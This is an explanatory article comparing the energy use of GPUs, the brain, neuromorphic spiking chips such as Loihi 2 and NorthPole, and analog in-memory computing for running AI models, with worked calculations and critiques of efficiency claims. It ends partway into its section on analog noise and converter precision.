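# Could neuromorphic, analog or organoid computing change the trajectory of advanced AI?

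## Where AI chips spend energy, and how the brain compares

Neuromorphic, analog and organoid computing are proposed alternatives to the digital chips that run almost all advanced artificial intelligence. A neuromorphic chip copies features of the brain in silicon, usually by having artificial neurons exchange brief all-or-nothing signals called spikes. Analog in-memory computing multiplies and adds inside the memory array, using voltages, currents or charges instead of binary arithmetic. A living-neuron computer passes signals through real neurons grown on electrodes, either as a flat layer or as a three-dimensional cluster called a brain organoid.

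Much of the interest in these alternatives comes from the brain. In their review *Computing inspired by the brain*, Brown and Varghese (2026) write that conventional computers still cannot match the brain's flexibility, parallel processing and energy efficiency. Judging whether other hardware could close that gap requires knowing how conventional hardware uses electricity, and most of it goes to moving data.

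### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer holds a table of weights, the adjustable numbers in which the network stores what it has learned. In mathematical terms the layer multiplies a matrix (the weights, W) by a vector (the incoming numbers, x), so that the first output is

y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + W₁₃x₃ + …

and each further output uses the next row of the table. The basic step, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum, is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Datasheets count it as two operations. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and one pass through it takes about 17 million MACs. A simple nonlinear function then adjusts the outputs before the next layer receives them.

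Large language models consist mostly of such layers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 at 140 gigabytes, with 16 bits per weight.

Training sets a model's weights. The model processes an example (the forward pass), a program measures the error, and a second pass works backward through the layers to find how each weight should change. Inference runs the finished model and needs only the forward pass. Patel and Singh use a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word); the forward pass alone takes two. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the 70-billion-weight model, compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹ to process a single token afterward. Training happens once, though, while inference repeats for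 every token for every user.

### What it costs to fetch a weight

The standard reference is a table that Mark Horowitz, a Stanford engineer, presented in 2014 for 45-nanometer chips. The computer architect John Hennessy was still showing a version of it in a 2026 talk at Stanford. His version lists 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit multiplication, 10 to 100 for a read from on-chip cache, and 1,300 to 2,600 for a read from DRAM, the main memory on separate chips. The DRAM figure covers 64 bits, so the common claim that memory takes a thousand times more energy than arithmetic is a bit unfair. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists 640 picojoules for a 16-bit DRAM read, which is still nearly 600 times the energy of the multiplication.

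Newer figures exist for Nvidia's A100 and H100, two GPUs widely used in data centers. Their off-chip memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor in the same package. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses A100 figures to predict the energy of whole AI workloads, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the H100. The table converts both papers' figures into the energy needed to use one 16-bit weight.

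| Picojoules per 16-bit weight | 45 nm chip | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.1 (multiply only) | 1.4 (one MAC) | 1.0 (one MAC) |
| Read from small on-chip memory | 8 | 25 | – |
| Read from larger on-chip memory | 11 | 75 | – |
| Read from off-chip memory | 640 | 210 | 187 |
| Off-chip read ÷ arithmetic | about 580 | about 150 | about 180 |

Both GPU papers take their component energies from the same group's measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But Karfakis and colleagues also checked their totals against the A100's own energy readings, and the average error across 127 single-GPU runs was 3.4% for inference and 4.4% for training.

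The main reason for the gap is distance. Sending a bit means charging and discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. In *Processor Memory Integration*, a talk from the chipmaker AMD, Wittig (2026) put the energy at about 12 picojoules per bit for memory elsewhere on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for memory bonded directly on top of the processor. The HBM figure that Karfakis and colleagues use for the A100 is higher, at about 13, because it includes 8.5 picojoules for moving the bit across the processor. Moving data takes most of the energy even inside the memory stack, over 74% when data streams out continuously, according to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip.

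The gap is real, but it has been shrinking. According to the chip-design software company Cadence, when Google's engineers updated the Horowitz table to the 7-nanometer generation, the energy needed for DRAM access had fallen by a factor of 6.3, while the energy for on-chip memory access had fallen by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. Comparing a new device with the 2014 figures therefore means comparing it with an outdated chip.

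Conventional chip designers can also reduce the energy spent moving data by fetching a number once and using it many times. Google's AI processors push data through a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers, each passing values on to its neighbors. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that this arrangement reuses each fetched number more than 100 times. If the 187 picojoules needed to fetch a weight are spread over 100 multiplications, they add under 2 picojoules to each. The saving depends on whether the workload can reuse the numbers it fetches.

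### Writing one token at a time

A language model answers in two phases. It first reads the prompt, and because it can process all the prompt's tokens together, it can use each weight fetched from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes reading as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic, and writing as inherently limited by memory. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that writing needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading.

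When a chip serves a single user, it reads each weight from memory, uses it in one MAC, and doesn't need it again until the next token. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte. Nvidia slides on the National Academies website list the B200 processor's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second and its peak speed as 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. That peak assumes the chip can skip many zeros; the ordinary rate is half as high. At the ordinary rate, the chip would have to do about 625 operations per byte to keep its multipliers busy, so two operations per byte would use about 0.3% of their capacity. Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 9 milliseconds per token, which limits output to about 114 tokens per second.

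Energy use follows the same pattern. Based on the H100 figures, reading Llama 3's 140 gigabytes uses about 13 joules per token, and the arithmetic uses about 0.07.

Operators reduce this energy by batching requests from many users, so that the chip computes one token for each user every time it reads the weights. With 64 users, the 13 joules needed to read the weights works out to 0.2 joules per token. At around 180 users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would use the same amount of energy.

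Batching has limits, however. The model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache, which it must reread for every token, and users can't share that traffic. Patel and Singh put the cache for a 70-billion-weight Llama at 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation and 43 gigabytes for a 128,000-token one. On the H100 figures, rereading the larger cache takes about 4 joules per token, whatever the batch size. Newer designs have a much smaller cache (DeepSeek R1, with 670 gigabytes of weights, needs about 1 gigabyte per user at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026)), but users now also run much longer conversations. Larger batches can make each user wait longer too, and a robot or phone may have only one user to serve.

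Energy per token therefore depends on how an operator runs a model as well as on the model and the chip. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) cites several-fold differences from batch size alone. A rival chip's energy advantage over a GPU may therefore be much smaller when the GPU serves a hundred people at once instead of one.

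Memory traffic doesn't explain everything, either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 with one user reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so something other than bandwidth was limiting it. When Karfakis and colleagues modeled 144 GPUs serving DeepSeek-V3, doubling arithmetic speed saved more energy per token (31%) than doubling memory bandwidth (26%), because faster arithmetic allowed larger batches within the same response time. Still, the long-run trend supports concern about memory. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

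Chip developers advertise TOPS per watt, which is trillions of operations per second divided by power, but the figure means very little unless readers know the numerical precision and whether memory is included. One TOPS per watt equals one operation per picojoule. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 achieves about 1.9 TOPS per watt for arithmetic alone, but only about 0.01 if each weight must be fetched from off-chip memory for a single use. Precision also affects the figure. In the Horowitz table, a 32-bit multiplication uses more than three times as much energy as a 16-bit one.

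### The brain's figures

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing it does with that power is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. According to the report, the brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. A neuron fires a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold, and at each synapse the spike slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. The size of that change is the synapse's strength, which roughly corresponds to a weight in an artificial neural network.

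Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, mostly on energy grounds. One analysis he cites found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of that order. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

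How many operations is one synaptic event? If all that matters is the nudge, a single addition captures it. One researcher whom Carlsmith discusses allows 40 operations for the way the electrical response rises and fades. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, spike or no spike, performs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. Dividing each count by 20 watts gives very different brains:

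| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|
| One per synaptic event | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 0.5–50 |
| Forty per synaptic event | 4 × 10¹⁴–4 × 10¹⁶ | 20–2,000 |
| One per synapse per millisecond | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ | 5,000–50,000 |

The brain is less energy-efficient than the H100's bare arithmetic at the low end of the first row, but thousands of times more efficient in the last row. If an operation means an exact multiplication, as it does on a chip, the brain is far less efficient. Someone who takes 20 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers uses about 400 joules of brain energy, while a GPU uses around a picojoule for the same calculation.

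Carlsmith estimates how many operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. He considers the question of how many the brain "really" performs badly posed, like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation leaned toward levels of detail that would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, while a later reply to Carlsmith, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for somewhat less than he does. None of these people has a working model of a brain to check their estimates against. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the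 worm across a wide range of situations.

The brain runs on 20 watts and handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, so it uses between 0.02 and 2 picojoules per event, including all of its upkeep. The H100's MAC, at about 1 picojoule, is within that range, but its memory access, at 187 picojoules, is far above it. This comparison holds fairly well despite the uncertainty. A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. This is probably the best physical reason to think that other hardware could save a lot of energy.

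### Less energy, or less data

A B200's ordinary peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is five times what Carlsmith thinks would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, though that peak is at 8-bit precision and his estimate sets aside memory limits. If he is anywhere near right, raw arithmetic is not the main thing one chip lacks compared with one brain. Much of the difference lies in the software, which for modern AI means what training can extract from data.

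Hence there are two separate hopes for brain-like hardware, which enthusiasts tend to conflate. One is energy efficiency, or using fewer joules for a given computation. The other is data efficiency, or needing fewer examples to learn a given skill. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. A chip that did the same arithmetic with a hundredth of the energy would not reduce the number of games the program needed.

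A system that needed only a few thousand games to learn would also save energy, on any chip, because it would do far less training. It could learn skills for which millions of examples do not exist, which cheaper electricity would not make possible. But once trained, it might use as much energy to run as before. Joules per operation are therefore no evidence of how well a system learns, and a dish of neurons that learned a task quickly could still use a lot of energy to compute.

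## Chips that compute with spikes

Like the brain, neuromorphic chips have neurons that communicate in spikes and memory placed beside the computation. Measurements suggest that the local memory saves more energy than the spikes do, though enthusiasts usually credit the spikes. IBM's NorthPole chip, which has local memory but no spikes, is the closest thing to a test of this.

### One neuron, step by step

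Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores a single number, its membrane potential v, which stands for the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. Time advances in steps. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write the update as

v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − θ·s(t) + x(t+1), where s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the sum of the weights of the inputs that have just spiked, λ is a number below 1 that makes the potential leak away, θ is the threshold, and s is the neuron's output.

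Take a neuron with λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and two inputs, A with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of 0.4. At step 1, A spikes and the potential rises to 0.5. At step 2 nothing arrives, and the potential leaks to 0.45. At step 3 both inputs spike, adding 0.9 to the 0.405 that remains, and the total of 1.305 crosses the threshold. The neuron fires. At step 4 the leak leaves 1.17, the reset subtracts 1, and the neuron starts again from 0.17. (Some versions reset to zero instead, which throws the surplus away.)

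This is a crude model of a real neuron. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 uses differential equations to describe how ions flow through the membrane, but Pan and colleagues consider it far too slow for language models.

### When silence saves energy

A spike always has the value 1, so multiplying it by a weight gives the weight, and the chip only has to add. When an input doesn't spike, the chip does no arithmetic for it and doesn't need its weight. This is called event-driven operation, because a core works when a spike arrives and does almost nothing otherwise.

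The catch is that the network has to run for several steps to produce one answer. Suppose a neuron has N inputs. In an ordinary dense layer it needs N multiply-accumulates. In a spiking layer, if a fraction s of the inputs fire at each step, it needs s × N additions per step, and s × N × T over T steps. If an addition and a multiply-accumulate cost the same, then

spiking energy ÷ dense energy = s × T.

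If 20% of neurons fire at each of four steps, the spiking network uses only a fifth less energy than the dense layer. Over ten steps, it would use twice as much as the dense layer.

Of course, the costs aren't really equal. The 45-nanometer figures that Pan and colleagues use put an 8-bit addition at 0.03 picojoules and an 8-bit multiply-accumulate at 0.23. But ordinary networks also contain many zeros, and a conventional chip can skip those too. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, combine the two effects in a simple condition for the arithmetic. Spiking wins if

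s × T < k × (1 − γ),

where k is the energy of a multiply-accumulate divided by that of an addition, and γ is the fraction of the ordinary network's values that are zero. With k = 1 and 80% zeros, s × T has to stay below 0.2, or 5% activity over four steps.

The full model also counts the energy used by memory and wiring, which is high for spikes. Sending one spike to a neighboring core takes about 3 picojoules, an average for Intel's first Loihi chip, while the addition it triggers takes 0.05. Sending a steady stream of ordinary numbers takes only 0.25 picojoules per bit, because the bits don't each need an address. Under these assumptions, a spiking network that runs for five steps uses less energy than a matched ordinary network only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs fire at each step.

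Yan and colleagues then put activity measured in real networks into the model. For VGG16, an older image classifier, on a standard set of small images, the spiking version saved energy only at three steps, where it used 1% less than the non-spiking version but was only 82% accurate. At four steps it used 3% more energy and was 91% accurate, and at five steps it used 41% more and was 92% accurate.

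Batching makes GPUs efficient but hurts spiking networks. When each weight fetched serves 64 inputs, fetching weights takes little energy per input, and moving spikes takes the most. For a network with 10% activity over four time steps, Yan and colleagues calculate that spiking matches the energy use of a non-spiking network only if the average spike travels less than about 0.05 to 0.08 hops between cores. With one input at a time, the limit is between 0.46 and 0.67 hops, and the published layouts they cite average 0.64 to 1.5. Spiking networks therefore compare best when serving a single user, which is also when GPUs are least efficient.

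Other analyses reach similar conclusions. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking versions of the transformer (the standard design of language models), found by modeling that they had a small advantage in arithmetic over a low-precision transformer but used more energy overall. A spiking neuron has to read and rewrite its potential at every step, which many earlier estimates left out. *STEP* also notes that an ordinary chip can get much the same saving without spikes by processing low-precision numbers one bit at a time and skipping the zero bits.

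Even spiking networks can run efficiently on conventional processors. In *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), conventional cores with added support for sparse data ran one layer of a spiking image classifier for 500 steps. The most efficient neuromorphic processor in the comparison used 2.4 times as much energy as the cores did at 16-bit precision and 4.4 times as much as they did at 8-bit.

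### Training a network that spikes

Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, which is hard to do with spikes. A small change in a neuron's potential usually has no effect on its output, but at the threshold the output jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so it gives the training program no information about how to adjust the weights.

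One solution is the surrogate gradient. The network uses real spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the program pretends that the jump was a smooth slope. It might use the derivative of an S-shaped curve centered on the threshold:

g(v) = β·σ(β(v − θ))·(1 − σ(β(v − θ))),

where σ is the S-shaped curve and β sets how steep it is. A neuron that came close to firing gets a strong correction, and one that was nowhere near gets almost none. The program has to trace the error back through every time step, so it also has to store the potentials from all of them. Pan and colleagues add that leaks and resets make the training of large models unstable, and that a fixed threshold leaves some neurons silent and others firing constantly.

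The other solution, conversion, is to train an ordinary network and then replace each of its numbers with a count of spikes, so that 0.6 becomes three spikes in five steps. This is much easier, but precise numbers need many steps. T steps can express only T + 1 values, so matching an 8-bit number takes 255 steps. Conversion works well at low precision. Yan and colleagues lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on VGG16, but 1.7 on another image network. Across five sensing tasks, such as recognizing spoken keywords, *EdgeSpike* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 91.4% for its spiking networks and 92.6% for ordinary 8-bit ones.

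### The chips

Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021 as a research chip, and researchers were still publishing new experiments on it in 2026. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. Weights have 8 bits. The cores run without a common clock but synchronize at the end of each time step. Users can program how a neuron behaves, and a message between neurons can carry a number of up to 32 bits instead of just a 1. Loihi 2 can therefore run networks that don't spike in the strict sense, and some of its best results come from them.

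The largest Loihi 2 system is Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in February 2024 (Sandia Lab News, *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, 2024). Intel says it has 1,152 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, draws at most 2,600 watts, and fits in a box the size of a microwave oven. It is a research machine, and The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reported that Intel would not commercialize it.

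Hala Point can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. At maximum power, it uses about 7 picojoules per synaptic event, compared with the brain's 0.02 to 2. An H100 GPU needs far more, about 188 picojoules, when it uses each weight only once, but the two machines are about equal when the GPU uses each weight 30 times. This comparison slightly favors the H100, because its figure covers only arithmetic and memory access, while Hala Point's covers the whole machine.

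All About Industries' *Hala Point Intel builds the largest neuromorphic network to date* reports that, by Intel's figures, Hala Point runs conventional neural networks at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second and more than 15 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt at 8 bits. At the machine's maximum power of 2,600 watts, 20 quadrillion operations per second is less than 8 TOPS per watt, so the two figures can't both describe the full machine at that power.

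Each SpiNNaker2 chip instead runs its neurons as software on 152 small Arm processors, of a kind common in microcontrollers. That makes it flexible but less efficient. *EdgeSpike* lists 11.4 picojoules per addition for SpiNNaker2, 8.1 for Loihi 2 and 6.3 for an ordinary microcontroller running code that skips the zeros. The microcontroller's figure suggests that much of the benefit of sparse activity doesn't require special hardware.

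*China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a machine from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab that simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. Such machines are less like a brain than their neuron counts suggest. Hala Point has one neuron for every 75 in a human brain, but only one synapse for every 800 to 8,000. Nobody has shown that filling a machine with simulated neurons makes it do anything useful.

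IBM's NorthPole is in most respects a conventional digital chip. It multiplies 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers and does not use spikes. Its design borrows from the brain by placing memory right beside the multipliers, with 192 megabytes spread across 256 cores. According to Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, the cores can read this memory at 13 terabytes per second. That is faster than the 8 terabytes per second of Nvidia's much newer B200. But 192 megabytes hold only about 400 million 4-bit weights. NorthPole is still a research prototype, though in June 2026 Dharmendra Modha, who leads IBM's work on brain-inspired computing, posted news that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had flight-tested the company's AI processor.

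### Small networks

Spiking chips do best on small networks that handle one input at a time. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), Loihi 2 ran a robot controller with 12.3% of the GPU's dynamic energy and more than twice its throughput, but with some loss of control performance. The paper's claim of 20 times better energy efficiency refers to energy multiplied by delay, while dynamic energy alone was about eight times lower. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026), Loihi 2 was slower than the GPU on an image-processing task but used much less dynamic energy.

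Dynamic energy excludes the energy hardware uses while idle, and a similar omission can inflate the largest efficiency claims. *All On-Board* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart entirely on the chip, with more than 1,000 times the energy efficiency of a CPU. Most of this advantage comes from a 600-fold difference in power. That figure evidently covers only the neural cores, because the board's conventional x86 cores drew 1.56 watts, and a CPU would have to draw more than 900 watts to use 600 times as much.

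The energy needed to interface with a chip can also exceed the energy the chip saves. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) ran networks of 4 to 512 neurons on SpiNNaker2. The neural simulation used less energy, but the single-chip system used 10 to 100 times as much energy for interfacing with the hardware as the CPU and GPU systems.

GPUs sometimes use less energy than neuromorphic chips. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimated the energy needed to check one sample from a metal 3D printer, using published figures for energy per operation. The estimates were 0.6 microjoules for the GPU, 0.82 for Loihi, 17.2 for the CPU and 22 for SpiNNaker2.

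Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (November 2026) reported a new spiking design that classifies emotions from brain recordings in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard neural networks. This could matter a great deal for a wearable device, but it has little bearing on data centers, where the models are thousands of times larger and the operator can batch requests.

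### Language models

NorthPole has the most thorough measurements on a language model of useful size. Appuswamy and colleagues ran a 3-billion-weight model on 16 NorthPole cards and on four kinds of Nvidia GPU. The table shows some of their results, converted to energy per token.

| Chip | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 1,720 |
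| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 209 |
| A100 | 64 | 20 | 125 |
| L4 | 64 | 46 | 52 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 24 |

IBM's headline figure is that NorthPole is 72.7 times more energy-efficient than an H100 serving one person. It is 2.2 times more energy-efficient than the L4, a low-power GPU, serving 64 people, although the L4 takes 46 times as long to produce each token. Both comparisons are valid, but the first is more relevant to someone who needs very fast responses and the second to someone who cares only about energy use per token.

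Some details of the comparison favor NorthPole. It used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs combined 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations (the values that pass between layers), because the team knew of no suitable 4-bit software for them. The team also couldn't measure GPU power at each batch size and assumed it was constant, which probably exaggerates the H100's energy use with one user. The GPUs had the advantage of newer manufacturing processes, at 4 to 7 nanometers compared with NorthPole's 12. NorthPole doesn't use spikes, and Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its result mainly to on-chip memory bandwidth and secondarily to lower precision.

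Larger models need many cards because their weights have to fit in on-chip memory. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards for an 8-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The model matched the accuracy of the 16-bit original and served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. The six servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,600 tokens per second, or roughly 1 joule per token. That is about 40 times the 24 millijoules for the smaller model, partly because the smaller figure covered only the cards and not the servers. The cards also form a chain, each handling one piece of the model, and with 28 users spread along more than 80 stages, about two-thirds of the chain is idle at any moment. More users would fill the idle stages, but their conversations also have to fit in on-chip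 memory. Doubling the length of each conversation from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens cuts the number of users to 14. A 120-billion-weight model would take 440 cards.

Abreu and colleagues adapted a much smaller model, with 370 million weights, to Loihi 2. The model avoids matrix multiplication because every weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale, so the chip only adds and subtracts. It also keeps a fixed-size memory of the conversation instead of a growing cache. On the chip, the weights have 8 bits and the activations have 16. They compared the Loihi 2 version with 16-bit transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small processor for robots and other devices, and with the same 370-million-weight model on an H100. All the comparisons are for one user and sequences of 8,000 tokens.

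| | Loihi 2 (estimated) | Jetson, 400M transformer | H100, same model as Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 812 | 9,900 |
| Reading, tokens per second | 6,632 | 2,258 | 51,600 |
| Reading, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

This is the source of the claim that Loihi 2 offers up to three times the throughput of an edge GPU for half the energy. The Loihi 2 numbers are preliminary, because the team had implemented one block of the model on one chip and estimated the rest. They also compared different models on different hardware, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from a model design that needs less computation. The Loihi 2 model also scored lower, averaging about 40% on six language tests, while a 500-million-weight Qwen model, which the team also ran on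 the Jetson with similar energy use, averaged 51%.

The H100 column does compare the same model, and Loihi 2 appears to have a 24-fold advantage when generating text. I would be wary of that number because the H100 generated only 13 tokens per second, which reflects poor software more than a limit of the chip. Appuswamy and colleagues got 406 tokens per second from an H100 with a model eight times larger. When reading long prompts, which keeps a GPU busy, the H100 was nearly eight times faster than Loihi 2 and used less than half the energy.

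Even taken at face value, the model's 370 million weights are about 1/190 of the number in the larger Llama 3 model from the previous section. If the full model needs the 32-chip system the team used in its tests, Hala Point could hold a model of about 13 billion weights at the same number of weights per chip.

The largest spiking language models have never run on a spiking chip. Pan and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made SpikingBrain by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary open model, into versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They trained these on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of conventional GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. During training, the "spikes" are whole numbers, which a suitable chip could later unpack into real spikes. Switching to spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the smaller model's average test score from 70.0% to 68.8%. SpikingBrain's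 best-known result, a more than 100-fold speedup in starting to answer a 4-million-token prompt, is an extrapolation from shorter prompts on H100s. The speedup comes from a more efficient way of handling long texts, not from spikes.

Spikes can be a handicap on a GPU. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compared a 194-million-weight spiking model with a 201-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On the same consumer GPU, GPT-2 generated text four times as fast and used about a third of the energy per token. GPT-2 also used less energy on a CPU, though the gap was smaller.

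The case for SpikingBrain therefore depends on chips that don't exist yet. Pan and colleagues estimate that the average value would need 1.13 spikes, each requiring one 8-bit addition, for a total of 0.034 picojoules. That is 85% less than an 8-bit multiply-accumulate and 98% less than a 16-bit one, but they acknowledge that the estimate assumes ideal hardware. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, presents a new 5-billion-weight model and replaces that estimate with a gate-by-gate simulation of a spiking multiplier the group designed. In the simulation, the multiplier drew 46% to 48% less power than an 8-bit multiplier and took up 71% less area.

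Neither figure includes the energy used to fetch weights from memory, which is most of the energy a GPU uses when it serves one user. Pan and colleagues describe SpikingBrain's activity as 69% sparse, but that counts empty time slots. A chip can skip fetching an input's weights only if that input sends no spikes at all, which is true of 18.4% of inputs. For a single user, spikes would avoid less than a fifth of the memory traffic. In a large batch they would avoid almost none, because the chip could skip an input's weights only if that input sent no spikes for any user.

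## Multiplying inside analog memory

Analog in-memory computing avoids the memory traffic that remains in spiking systems, because the cell that stores a weight also multiplies by it. Researchers report very large energy savings, but most of the largest figures come from simulations, and the arithmetic is only approximate.

### From voltages to sums

An analog array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, represents a weight. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns an input number into a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals that voltage times the cell's conductance, so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire, by Kirchhoff's law. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column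 turns the total back into a number. All the columns work at once, so the array multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step.

Take a layer with two inputs, 2 and 1, and two outputs:

y₁ = (2 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 4.5

y₂ = (1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 5.0

Let 0.1 volts stand for an input of 1, and 10 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) for a weight of 1. The DACs put 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second. The cells in the first column have conductances of 20 and 5 µS, so they pass 4 and 0.5 microamps (µA), and the wire carries 4.5. The cells in the second column, at 10 and 30 µS, pass 2 and 3 microamps, for a total of 5. One microamp stands for 1, so the currents are the answers. (Conductance can't be negative, so many designs use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.)

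Now suppose that every cell is off by 10%, with the first column too high and the second too low.

| | Intended cells | Intended current | Actual cells | Actual current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 20 and 5 µS | 4.5 µA | 22 and 5.5 µS | 4.95 µA |
| Column 2 | 10 and 30 µS | 5.0 µA | 9 and 27 µS | 4.5 µA |

The first output is larger, but the second should have been. If these were a language model's scores for two candidate words, the model would pick the wrong word.

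Real columns add many more currents, and some of the errors cancel. But some of the currents cancel too, because a layer has both positive and negative weights. If both cancel at random, a 10% error in each cell still leaves an error of roughly 10% in a typical output.

### Noise, drift and the price of a bit

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), an IBM-led paper, sorts the causes of these errors by whether they change over time. To store a weight, the chip pulses a cell, checks its conductance, and repeats until the value is close enough. The remaining error, called programming noise, stays fixed while the model runs. Read noise differs from one reading to the next. Drift is a slow fall in conductance, most noticeable in phase-change memory. Temperature also shifts conductance. Calibration can correct the systematic part of these errors but not the random part.

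The converters add rounding errors, and making them more precise is expensive. Storing a signal of voltage V on a capacitor C takes an energy of about CV². Heat makes that voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. To tell 2ᵇ levels apart, the circuit needs fluctuations smaller than the gap between levels, V/2ᵇ. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

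CV² > kT × 4ᵇ.

Each extra bit therefore takes four times the energy, so going from 4 to 8 bits takes 4⁴, or 256, times as much. Averaging leads to the same rule, because halving random noise takes four readings. In a digital multiplier, energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 4 to 8 bits uses only about four times as much.

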